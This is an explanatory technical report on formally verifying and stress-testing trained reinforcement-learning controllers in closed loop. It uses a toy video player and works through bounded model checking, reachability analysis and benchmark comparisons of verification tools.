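# Formal verification and worst-case search for reinforcement-learning controllers in closed loop

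## What is a closed-loop reinforcement-learning controller, and what could be guaranteed about it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. A reinforcement-learning controller is a neural network trained this way that makes decisions for a system such as a video player, an internet connection or a group of servers. Its weights no longer change, and it repeatedly takes in measurements and outputs an action.

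The controller works in a closed loop. Each action changes the state of the system, and the changed state produces the next measurements. A controller with a good average score in testing may still do badly under some rare sequence of conditions. Engineers have two main ways to check for this, which support different claims about the controller. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually by machine, that a property holds in every run of a stated model of the system. Worst-case search looks for one concrete sequence of conditions in which the controller does far worse than was achievable.

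### A video player with three decisions

In a small example, a player shows a video of three one-second chunks. Before each download, the controller picks a bitrate of 3 Mbit/s or 1 Mbit/s, which determines both the sharpness of the picture and the size of the chunk (3 megabits or 1). During the download, the bandwidth is either 3 Mbit/s (H) or 1 Mbit/s (L). The download time d is the chunk's size divided by the bandwidth, so it ranges from a third of a second to three seconds.

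Meanwhile, the viewer watches video that the player has already stored in its buffer. The buffer holds B seconds of video, and B starts at 1. While a new chunk downloads for d seconds, the buffer drains, but not below zero. It gains one second when the chunk arrives, so B becomes max(B − d, 0) + 1. If d exceeds B, the picture freezes for d − B seconds, which is called a stall.

The *action* is the bitrate. The *observation* is what the controller receives before acting, here the buffer level and the last bandwidth it measured. A *policy* is a rule that turns observations into actions. The trained network is such a rule, so "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing here. The *reward* for a chunk is its bitrate in Mbit/s minus 4 times the seconds stalled. The *horizon* T is the number of decisions in a run, here three. A *scenario* e is the full sequence of outside conditions in a run,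 here a word such as HLH. The *return* J(π; e) is the total reward that controller π collects in scenario e, or the expected total if chance is involved.

The controller for this player follows a plausible rule. It picks the low bitrate first, having measured nothing yet, and after that it picks the bitrate equal to the last bandwidth it measured. In the scenario HLH the run goes like this:

| Chunk | Bandwidth | Bitrate | Buffer before | Download time | Stall | Reward | Buffer after |
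|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 5/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5/3 | 3 | 4/3 | −7/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 5/3 |

The return is −1/3. Playback stalls on the second chunk, where the controller requests 3 megabits because the network has just delivered at 3 Mbit/s, and the bandwidth then drops. The length of the stall depends on the first chunk. Fetching a small file over a fast link left 5/3 seconds of video in the buffer, which covered part of the three-second download. Had the controller started with the high bitrate, it would have earned 3 instead of 1 on the first chunk but begun the second with only 1 second in the buffer. With the same second action and bandwidth, the stall would then have lasted 2 seconds, and the second reward would have been −5 instead of −7/3. The loss of 8/3 on the second chunk would have outweighed the gain of 2 on the first.

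This controller doesn't use the buffer level, so its first action affects its later rewards but not its later actions. With a controller that did use it, the later actions would change too, and the two runs could diverge further.

### Three real controllers

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) describes a controller, Pensieve, trained to choose among six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kbit/s, for each roughly four-second chunk of a video. In the paper's simplest reward formula, the reward is the bitrate in Mbit/s, minus 4.3 times the seconds stalled, minus the size of any change in bitrate between neighbouring chunks.

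*Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control* (Yen, Abbasloo and Chao, 2023) presents Sage, a congestion controller. Sage regulates how many packets a sender has in flight, to use a network path fully without overloading it. At each step it takes 69 numbers describing delay, delivery rate and loss, and outputs the factor by which to multiply the number of packets in flight.

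This report uses "Park" to mean a load-balancing controller, as *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) does. Strictly, Park is a platform for reinforcement-learning experiments on computer systems, described in *Park* (Mao, Negi and colleagues, 2019). The controller sends each arriving job to one of ten servers, given the job's size and an estimate of the load on each server, and it loses reward for as long as jobs remain unfinished.

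The contents of the scenario depend on the controller. Hè and colleagues, whose search framework ReGuard tests all three, vary the bandwidth for Pensieve; the bandwidth, packet loss and delay for Sage; and the arrival times and sizes of jobs for Park. The video buffer, the packets queuing on the path and the work waiting at each server belong to the state instead, because the controller's actions help shape them.

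Drawing that line takes some care because the bandwidth a video player measures can depend on what it requests. In the Pensieve study, Mao and colleagues streamed video over an emulated 6 Mbit/s link and found that a player fetching small, low-bitrate chunks got less throughput than one fetching large chunks, because the connection dropped back to a slow start after each idle spell. Pensieve's training simulator, whose buffer rule is close to the toy's, treats bandwidth as independent of the player's requests. This assumption holds well if the video server turns off the slow restart.

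A controller usually does not observe the whole state, either. Park's controller has only its own estimate of the work outstanding at each server. Sage's network keeps an internal memory between steps, so the same 69 input numbers can lead to different actions, and any analysis of a run has to count that memory as part of the state. Sage also samples its action from a distribution that the network outputs, which is one reason for defining the return as an expectation.

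### One decision and a whole run

Many of the properties that engineers want to check concern only a single decision, not what happens after the action. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) write these properties as a comparison between two decisions of the same controller. For every input x in a given range and every small shift s within given limits, the actions π(x) and π(x + s) must not differ in an unwanted way. For Pensieve, they require that a slightly higher measured throughput or a slightly fuller buffer never lead to a much lower bitrate, and that small measurement errors never move the bitrate by many levels.

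*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise properties, which concern a single decision, from multi-step properties, which concern a whole run. It illustrates them with a robot that navigates by laser range-finder. A step-wise property is that when an obstacle lies straight ahead, no small sensor error makes the robot choose to go forward. A multi-step property is that from every permitted starting position, the robot never collides with anything. Checking the step-wise property requires only the network, but checking the multi-step property also requires a description of how the robot moves, because collisions depend on what happens after each decision.

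Zangooei and colleagues point out that a one-decision property, once proved for a whole range of inputs, covers every decision made within that range, however the system got there. The guarantee therefore extends over time in a sense, but it only covers how actions relate to inputs, so a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over the run.

One reason is that consistent decisions need not be good ones. Zangooei and colleagues note that a network that always puts out the same action passes such tests trivially. In the toy, a player that always picks the high bitrate is perfectly robust, but in scenario LLL it stalls for 2 seconds on every chunk and returns −15, while always picking the low bitrate would return 3. The toy's own controller is a less trivial example. A higher bandwidth measurement never lowers its bitrate, and the buffer level never affects its choice. If it rounds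 a noisy measurement to the nearer of 1 and 3, an error below 1 Mbit/s never changes its choice either. It then has all three of the properties listed for Pensieve, but it still freezes the picture for 4/3 seconds in HLH.

The other reason is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a longer video starts with 2 seconds in the buffer, and the controller keeps choosing chunks that take 1.1 seconds to download. Each choice drains the buffer by only a tenth of a second. The first ten chunks arrive in time, but the eleventh stalls, and so does every chunk after it. Small differences between two runs build up in the same way. Robustness limits how far apart two actions can be when the inputs are close, but after enough steps the inputs may no longer be close, and then robustness doesn't limit the difference between the actions.

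Yen and colleagues saw something similar with four networks trained to imitate existing congestion-control schemes action by action, all of which did poorly compared with Sage. They say this is partly because a sender's actions strongly affect what it observes later, so an imitator ends up in states unlike those in its training data, where its skill at copying single actions helps little.

### Regret and the worst-case gap

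Avoiding a collision is a yes-or-no matter. How well a controller streams video is a matter of degree, and a low return does not by itself show that the controller is at fault, since the network may have been too poor for anyone to do better. Regret allows for this by comparing the controller with a reference in the same scenario. Following Hè and colleagues, let Π be a set of reference policies. The regret, or performance gap, of controller π in scenario e is

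R(e) = [ max over π′ in Π of J(π′; e) ] − J(π; e),

and the worst-case gap is the largest regret over the set E of scenarios that count as feasible:

G* = max over e in E of R(e).

In the toy example, we let the reference set contain every possible bitrate sequence. The best sequence in HLH is high, low, high, which never stalls and earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. The controller earned −1/3, so its regret in HLH is 22/3.

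That number depends on which player is used as the reference. The sequence high, low, high is the best plan for a player that knows all three bandwidths in advance, which no real player does. A player that always picks the low bitrate doesn't need this knowledge and scores 3 in HLH. If it is the only reference, the regret falls to 10/3.

The feasible set matters just as much. Hè and colleagues let the network's operator define it through constraints such as a cap on packet loss or on how fast capacity may change. If the operator of the toy network could rule out drops from H to L, the regret on HLH would no longer count.

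Yen and colleagues trained Sage with two rewards, one that weighs throughput and loss against delay and one for sharing a link fairly with other traffic. Hè and colleagues score Sage with a weighted sum of delivery rate, delay and loss, and leave fairness between senders to future work. A large gap for Sage is therefore measured in that weighted sum, which is not quite what Sage was trained to maximise.

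### For every scenario, for some scenario, for most scenarios

Proving an upper bound, G* ≤ U, requires covering every feasible scenario, either by running each one or by an argument that applies to all of them. A crude argument works for the toy example. The buffer always holds at least 1 second when a download starts, so no stall lasts more than 2 seconds and no chunk earns less than 3 − 8 = −5. The controller's first choice, the low bitrate, never causes a stall and always earns exactly 1, so the controller's return is at least 1 − 5 − 5 = −9 under any network conditions. No policy can earn more than 9, so G* ≤ 9 − (−9) = 18.

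This guarantee is valid but not very useful. Comparing all eight bitrate sequences in each of the eight scenarios would give the exact value. Real controllers have far too many scenarios for that, so an upper bound for them requires a model of the environment that is precise enough to reason about. Formal verification aims to prove claims about every scenario, although the properties that Marzari and colleagues survey are mostly yes-or-no (the system never enters an unsafe state, or it always reaches its goal) rather than bounds on regret.

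One scenario is enough to prove a lower bound, G* ≥ L. The evidence consists of a feasible scenario, the controller's return in it, and the return of any one policy from the reference set. In the toy example with the full reference set, which contains every bitrate sequence, the scenario HLH and the always-low sequence prove G* ≥ 10/3, while HLH and the sequence high, low, high prove G* ≥ 22/3. Anyone can check these bounds by replaying the runs, which requires the ability to run the environment but not a formal model of it. The other seven scenarios don't need to be checked because they cannot lower G*.

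If the run is random, a single replay gives only one sample of each return, so the evidence must include enough repeats to estimate the expectation accurately. A lower bound L also gives no reassurance, however small it is. From the two arguments above, we know only that G* for the toy example lies between 22/3 and 18.

A claim about most scenarios, unlike the other two, requires a probability distribution over scenarios. It states that the regret stays below some value r in at least, say, 99% of the scenarios drawn from that distribution. The usual evidence is a set of independent random runs, and the claim carries a confidence level because the runs may have missed bad scenarios by chance. If n runs all stay below r, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/n of all scenarios exceed it, so 300 such runs support the 99% claim. Marzari and colleagues call such results probabilistic guarantees,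 as opposed to formal ones, and observe that they scale better because they do not cover the worst case.

Giving it up can hide rare scenarios. Suppose each bandwidth in the toy example is H with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The scenario HLH then has probability 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, just under 1%, so a true statement about 99% of runs can exclude it.

The choice of distribution needs as much scrutiny as the percentage. Mao and colleagues reported that Pensieve improved average viewing quality by 12–25% over the best existing scheme, using recorded traces of American broadband and Norwegian mobile connections. A few very good runs can raise such an average. They also kept only traces with an average throughput below 6 Mbit/s and a minimum above 0.2 Mbit/s, to leave out cases where the choice of bitrate is trivial or where the network cannot carry any of the bitrates for long.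 This filter is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it means the result does not cover a viewer whose connection drops below 0.2 Mbit/s for a few seconds in a tunnel.

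## How do formal verifiers handle a controller in closed loop, and how far do they reach?

To prove anything about a whole run, a verifier needs the trained network, the set of possible starting states, a rule that gives the next state, the horizon T and a property to check. Most tools check *reach-avoid* properties, which require the system to stay out of a set of unsafe states at every step, to enter a set of goal states at some step, or both. For the video player of the last section, "no stall lasts longer than 1.5 seconds" is an avoid property. A lower limit on the return also fits this form if the state includes the reward collected so far. A limit on regret is harder to express because the verifier would also have to follow the best reference policy through the same scenario.

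Verifiers mainly use two techniques. *Bounded model checking* writes all T steps as one large formula and searches for a run that breaks the property. *Reachability analysis* computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in.

### One formula for the whole run

In the toy player, let b_t be the bandwidth during chunk t, r_t the bitrate, d_t the download time, s_t the stall and B_t the buffer before the download. Each chunk obeys four rules:

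- r_t = b_{t−1}, except that r_1 = 1
- d_t = r_t / b_t, where b_t is 1 or 3
- s_t = max(d_t − B_t, 0)
- B_{t+1} = max(B_t − d_t, 0) + 1, with B_1 = 1

For a run of three chunks, an engineer writes these rules out three times, with new variables each time, and adds the condition that s_1, s_2 or s_3 exceeds 1.5, which is the opposite of the desired property. A solver then looks for values that satisfy every line. If it finds some, they describe a complete run that breaks the property and that anyone can replay. If it proves that none exist, the property holds in every run of three chunks.

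No such values exist here, because the longest stall in any of the eight scenarios is 4/3 seconds, which is below the limit of 1.5 seconds. With a limit of 1 second, the solver would find a high bandwidth followed by a low one, which is how scenario HLH begins.

In a real controller, a neural network replaces the rule r_t = b_{t−1}, so the formula contains T copies of the network. The copies share their weights, but every neuron gets a new variable in each copy. The result is called "bounded" because it covers steps only up to T.

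### One neuron, exactly and approximately

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs to a number x and applies a simple function to it. The most common one in these controllers is the ReLU, y = max(0, x). Suppose the verifier already knows that x lies between l and u. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is *unstable*, meaning that either case of the maximum could apply. An exact encoding adds a variable z that can only be 0 or 1:

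y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·z,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

The formula forces y = x and x ≥ 0 when z = 1, and y = 0 and x ≤ 0 when z = 0. Everything except the restriction on z is linear, so standard software for mixed-integer linear programs can handle the formula. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of z, though good solvers usually rule out most of them in bulk. But verifying a neural network is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so no known method is fast on every instance.

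A *linear relaxation* avoids the cases by giving up exactness. It keeps only two straight lines that enclose the ReLU:

αx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

A verifier combines these lines layer by layer to get linear bounds on the network's output in terms of its input. The calculation is quick and runs well on graphics processors. But the lines also allow pairs of x and y that the neuron never produces, so the bounds can be too loose to prove a true property.

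A network with two neurons shows this. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its output is f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), and we want to prove that f never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is ½, at x = ½. The relaxation uses the upper line of the first neuron and the lower line of the second, which enters with a minus sign:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½).

With α = 0 this gives a bound of 1. The best choice, α = ¼, gives ¾, which is still too high.

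*Branch-and-bound* then splits the problem. For x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, so f = 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and with α = ½ the bound becomes x − (x − ½) = ½. Both halves stay below 0.6, which proves the property. In general, the verifier computes bounds for each subproblem on its list. It drops a subproblem if the bounds prove the property there, stops if it finds a real violation, and otherwise splits the subproblem again, either by dividing an input range in two or by fixing an unstable neuron to one of its two cases. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best verifiers for networks in isolation combine linear bounds and splitting in this way.

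### An early test on network controllers

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the one-formula approach to three reinforcement-learning controllers from computer networking. Their first tool, whiRL 1.0, used bounded model checking. It could find violations, but it could prove useful properties only under strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after a few steps. whiRL 2.0 adds k-induction, which can prove a property for runs of any length by checking k consecutive steps that may start from any state. Both tools build the formula and pass it to a separate solver.

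The three controllers were Aurora, which adjusts the rate at which a sender transmits; Pensieve; and DeepRM, which assigns the processors and memory of a computer cluster to waiting jobs. whiRL 2.0 proved the following properties on a desktop computer with six processor cores:

| Controller | Property proved | Decisions in the query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises its rate | 2 | a few seconds |
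| Aurora | If at most half of what it sends gets through, it eventually lowers its rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | After a series of slow downloads, the top bitrate is not its most probable choice | 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | If all waiting jobs are identical, it prefers starting job 2 to waiting | 1 | a few seconds |

Aurora's tiny network takes 30 inputs, three measurements from each of the last ten steps, and has a single hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. Five copies contain 240 neurons. The first result means that under lasting excellent conditions, Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions. The second guarantees that it lowers its rate at least once in any five. The two queries check different properties, so the three extra steps may not account for all of the increase from seconds to hours, but the increase does show that only a few steps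 were practical to verify.

The formula for Aurora also places few constraints on the network path. Consecutive inputs must agree on the nine steps they share, and the three measurements from the newest step may take any values within the assumed conditions. The proof therefore covers many possible paths, but only while those conditions hold.

The Pensieve result is narrower than it sounds because the formal property covers only cases where the buffer holds 4 seconds of video and the last eight downloads all took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The proof doesn't cover histories that mix fast and slow downloads, which cause problems for the toy controller.

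Earlier work had found cases in which DeepRM tried to start a job when the cluster had no free resources. Amir and colleagues showed that these cases were not exceptions by proving that whenever the five jobs in the queue are identical, the network assigns a higher probability to starting the second one than to waiting, however busy the cluster is.

### Pushing a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts from the set X_0 of all permitted initial states. The set X_{t+1} contains every state the system can reach in one step from X_t under any permitted outside conditions. These exact sets usually have shapes that no tool can store, so the tool computes a simpler set X̂_t that contains X_t, called an over-approximation. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* why this containment holds at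 every step. The first computed set contains all initial states. If X̂_t contains X_t, and X̂_{t+1} contains everything reachable in one step from X̂_t, then X̂_{t+1} also contains X_{t+1}.

If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, no run reaches one. If one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal, every run reaches the goal.

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each state variable its own range. In the toy player, the state is the buffer B and the last measured bandwidth m. After the first chunk, only two states are possible: B = 5/3 with m = 3, or B = 1 with m = 1. The smallest box around them is 1 ≤ B ≤ 5/3 and 1 ≤ m ≤ 3. It also contains B = 1 with m = 3, which never occurs. From there, the controller would request 3 megabits, and a drop in bandwidth would freeze the picture for 2 seconds. The box analysis therefore cannot prove that stalls stay below 1.5 seconds,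 although they do. The excess also carries over to later steps. After the second chunk, the box allows up to 7/3 seconds in the buffer, while the true maximum is still 5/3.

One remedy is to track how the variables depend on each other. After the first chunk, B = (m + 2)/3 in both possible states. The second download takes at most m seconds, so the stall is at most m − (m + 2)/3 = (2m − 2)/3, which never exceeds 4/3. Akinwande and colleagues call this *symbolic* analysis. It carries linear bounds in terms of the initial state and the outside conditions across many steps, whereas *concrete* analysis encloses the reachable states in a box after each step. The other remedy is to split the analysis into separate cases for a high and a low first bandwidth. Each box then shrinks to a single state, and the longest stall is again 4/3. Both remedies take more computation than a single box.

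A vehicle's rules of motion are more complicated than the toy's. A car with speed v and heading θ moves forward or sideways by amounts that involve v·cos θ and v·sin θ, and the verifier has to enclose these terms too. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, approximates them with polynomials that have a guaranteed error margin, and stores the states in polynomial zonotopes, which are shapes that can be slanted and curved. OvertPoly, from Stanford, encloses each nonlinear term between surfaces made of flat pieces and encodes every ReLU exactly, so it has to solve mixed-integer programs.

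CLIPPER, a tool Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, starts from the same surfaces as OvertPoly. It replaces them, over the current box, with one plane above the true function and one below. The system's dynamics then have the same form as a relaxed layer of neurons, so the T steps become one long network to which linear bounds apply throughout. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable mid-run as well as at the start. On two benchmarks, with 96 subproblems each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the inputs alone.

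### Starting from the end

The analysis can also run backward, from the unsafe states or the goal. Because outside conditions vary, a verifier has to distinguish states that *may* lead to a target from states that *must*. In the toy example, suppose the last measured bandwidth was 3. The controller will request 3 megabits, which takes 3 seconds to download if the bandwidth drops. The next chunk may therefore stall if the buffer holds less than 3 seconds, but it must arrive in time if the buffer holds 3 seconds or more.

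To prove that the system avoids danger, a verifier can approximate the set of states that may lead there, as long as it leaves none out. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the approximation must include only states that are certain to get there, though it may miss some of them.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. FABRIC computes forward sets for at least three quarters of the horizon and backward sets for the rest. If the last forward set lies inside the backward "must" set, every run reaches the goal. To verify the avoid property, no forward set can overlap the unsafe states, and the last one also can't overlap the backward "may" sets.

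Whether FABRIC saves time depends on the controller. For the largest controller of a simulated car, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC needed 385 seconds for the reach property and 409 for the avoid property. For a controller that steadies a cart, FABRIC raised the time from about 3 seconds to 26. For the largest controller of a rotating body, it raised the total time from 7,223 to 14,841 seconds, although it proved the avoid property faster.

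### Twelve benchmark instances in 2026

The main shared test for such tools is ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition with a category for systems under neural-network control. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the suite used in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The instances cover nine systems: adaptive cruise control (ACC), a cart with a rotating weight (TORA), a simple car (Unicycle), a pendulum, an airplane, a rotating rigid body (Attitude Control), a quadrotor drone, a docking spacecraft and a robot that drives around an obstacle (Navigation). The original models run in continuous time, but for this comparison every tool analysed a version that advances in fixed time steps, each adding the current rate of change times the step length to the state (the forward Euler method).

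The times below are in seconds, and the third column gives the number of steps. "No violation found" means that random sampling found no failure and no tool in the comparison proved the property.

| Instance | State variables | Steps | Does the property hold? | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 6 | 50 | yes | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | yes | 0.7 | 562.0 | 2.0 |
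| TORA 2 | 4 | 10 | no | 0.3 | unsupported | 17.3 |
| TORA 3 | 4 | 10 | no | 0.1 | unsupported | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | yes | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 13.3 |
| Single Pendulum | 2 | 20 | no | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | no | 14.6 | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Attitude Control | 6 | 30 | yes | 3.5 | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no violation found | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |
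| Spacecraft Docking | 4 | 40 | no violation found | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | yes | 865.1 | unsupported | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | yes | 105.5 | unsupported | 7.4 |

CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve instances, more than any other tool in the comparison. It proved the property in six of them. In the four where the property fails, it only computed the reachable sets, which measures speed and precision but certifies nothing. CORA handled eight instances and OvertPoly four; immrax handled seven, CROWN-Reach four and OVERTVerify four, and none of these last three solved Quadrotor or Spacecraft Docking.

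OvertPoly cannot handle some of the instances, mostly because of its exact encoding. The encoding requires ReLU neurons, which rules out seven instances, and the Airplane problem is too large for it. On the instances both tools can handle, CLIPPER is 5 to 800 times faster than OvertPoly. CORA failed on Airplane and Attitude Control, which have many state variables, but it was faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle and both Navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER is slower on these because the vehicles turn. CLIPPER stores states in axis-aligned boxes, which have to grow to enclose a rotating set.

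CLIPPER can split neurons, but it never did so on these twelve instances. The Unicycle controller has 500 neurons, and only seven were unstable in the first pass. Most of the looseness came from the equations of motion. The suite is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform with a large network in the loop. The competition's networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, whereas Sage takes 69 inputs.

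Few of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, and most learned to imitate an existing controller. The exceptions that Sasaki and colleagues describe are the docking spacecraft and the two Navigation robots. The Navigation pair shows that training can make verification easier. The second controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states to make it robust, and CLIPPER certified it eight times faster than the first.

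### What the 2026 competition changes

The report by Sasaki and colleagues on the 2026 competition appeared in July, two months before CLIPPER. It covers four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on the original continuous-time models. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the Quadrotor, one of the two unsolved instances, so it is now unsolved only in the fixed-step version. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, which split the set of initial states into 1,024 pieces, took 3,466. JuliaReach verified the Quadrotor only for initial ranges a hundred times narrower.

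Spacecraft Docking remains unsolved in both versions. Its equations are simple and linear, and its controller has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA stopped without a proof after 95 seconds. Its reachable set had grown uncontrollably, although its simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property, but only with the range of initial speeds halved.

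The competition also includes a double pendulum, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and CartPole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), none of which are in the CLIPPER comparison. CartPole was hard for most tools. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in a 10-second run. CORA could verify it only after shrinking the initial ranges to 40% of their original width.

The two sets of results also disagree about whether some properties are true. TORA 2, TORA 3 and the Single Pendulum fail in the fixed-step comparison, yet CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the continuous-time originals. The two pendulum versions have the same network, initial states and required angles, but they model time differently. In a third variant, used by immrax, the controller reacts continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and a simulated pendulum misses the safe range. Each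 result can be correct for its own model, so an engineer relying on one of these proofs has to decide which model the real pendulum resembles.

### What an inconclusive result means

A reachability tool proves a property when its computed sets satisfy it. Otherwise, the tool reports "inconclusive" or "unknown". The computed sets contain states that never occur, and an overlap with the unsafe states may consist entirely of these. In the toy example, the box analysis allowed a stall of 2 seconds because it included a state that no run reaches. Xie and Alanwar write that "unknown" carries no information, because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones that the tool enclosed too loosely.

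In the table, CORA was inconclusive both on Airplane, where the property fails, and on Attitude Control, where CLIPPER proved that it holds. Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual run that violates the property. In the competition, CORA therefore simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, and if one violates the property, it confirms the violation with a rigorous calculation.

A larger example is an emergency braking system that Akinwande and colleagues also studied. Its controller takes camera images as input, which a second neural network generates from the distance to a stopped obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulation found crashes starting from 3,463 of them. A verifier proved 2,669 safe, using formulas that covered up to three decisions at a time, and the results for the other 3,868 were inconclusive.

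Akinwande and colleagues showed that 1,116 of those cells are safe. For 1,105 of them, they did not need to analyse the network, because drag alone would stop the car before it reached the obstacle even if the controller never braked. The earlier verifier had failed on these cells because its approximations were too loose, although no controller could have caused a crash from them. The remaining 2,752 cells are still undecided.

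## Why does the difficulty grow with time and with the number of state variables?

A verifier has more cases to check when runs are longer or the state has more variables. Its approximations also tend to get looser with every step. Both effects can grow quickly, as a few small calculations show.

### On/off cases

In the formula for a whole run, every unstable ReLU neuron adds one on/off choice per step. A controller with 100 neurons therefore has up to 5,000 choices in a 50-step run, which give up to 2^5000 (about 10^1505) combinations.

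Most combinations of neurons being on or off never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. These boundaries divide the space into regions, each with one combination. With 32 neurons and three inputs, there are at most 5,489 regions, although 32 neurons have more than 4 billion on-off combinations. With 12 inputs, the maximum rises to 462 million regions.

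Even in a tiny system, though, repetition can make every combination occur. Let the state be one number x between 0 and 1, and let the next state be 2x − 4·ReLU(x − ½). The state doubles if it is below ½ and becomes 2 − 2x otherwise. The graph of the new state against the starting state has two straight pieces after one step, four after two steps, and 2^50 (about 10^15) after 50 steps, one for each combination of on and off. This happens because the system doubles small distances between states at every step. A good controller usually brings different runs closer together instead, so more and more neurons are certain to be on or certain to be off.

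Solvers also avoid listing all the cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that splitting every neuron into its two cases was practical only for very small networks. Their solver lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron only if the repairs keep failing. It proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, but each property concerned a single decision.

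### The wrapping effect

In the toy player, the box analysis included a buffer state that no run reaches. Over many steps, such an excess can grow exponentially.

Suppose the state is a point in the plane, and each step rotates it around the origin by 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. The possible initial states form a square centred on the origin. Rotation tilts this square but doesn't change its size. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in a new box, which is wider by a factor of

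cos 0.1 + sin 0.1 ≈ 1.095.

The next step rotates the whole new box, including the corners that no run reaches, and the tool has to enclose the result in a larger box. After 50 steps, the box is about 93 times as wide as the original square and has 8,600 times its area, though the true set hasn't grown. Researchers call this the *wrapping effect*. Shorter steps don't help. If the same total rotation takes 500 steps of 0.01 radian, the final box is 141 times as wide as the original square.

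The problem can be harder to notice in a system that settles down, because the box may shrink too. If each step also shrinks all distances by 10%, it multiplies the width of the box by 0.9 × 1.095, or about 0.985. After 50 steps the box is about half its original width, while the true set is half a percent of its original width.

A similar loss occurs when a tool treats the controller and the system separately. Suppose the next state is x − u and the controller sets u = x/2. The state then halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −½ and ½. A tool that keeps only these two ranges computes that x − u lies between −1½ and 1½, because it allows x = 1 together with u = −½, an action the controller never takes in that state. The computed range grows by half at every step. After 50 steps it is about 640 million times its original width, although the controller has brought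 the state very close to zero.

Both problems disappear if the tool writes each later state in terms of the initial one. In the rotation example, the 50 steps combine into a single rotation by 5 radians. Enclosing the square only at the end gives a box 1.24 times as wide as the original, and no angle could make it more than 1.42 times as wide. In the halving example, x − x/2 simplifies to x/2 before the tool puts in any ranges. CLIPPER's symbolic analysis does the same for nonlinear systems, using linear bounds.

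Symbolic analysis takes more computation than boxes because every bound must refer to the initial state and all outside disturbances so far. With 12 state variables and 12 disturbances at each of 50 steps, a bound on the final state has 612 coefficients. If the tool needs bounds at every step and traces each one back to the start, it goes through 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps instead of 50. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use boxes by default and apply symbolic analysis only at steps where a check fails.

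CLIPPER still needs the boxes because it relaxes each neuron and each nonlinear term over a range that comes from a preliminary box analysis. Loose boxes therefore loosen the symbolic bounds too. If CLIPPER splits the states in the middle of a run, it has to recompute the boxes for the remaining steps in every part.

Slanted shapes, such as those in CORA, are an alternative because they can rotate without growing. But each relaxed neuron or nonlinear term can add another direction to the shape. A tool eventually has to merge some of these directions to keep the calculation manageable, and merging brings back part of the excess.

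### The curse of dimensionality

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the set of states into smaller cells. With ten cells per variable, a system with two variables has 100 cells, and one with four has 10,000. The airplane and quadrotor benchmarks have 12 variables, so they have 10^12 cells. A computer that checks a million cells per second would need almost 12 days to go through them once, and a thirteenth variable would raise this to nearly four months.

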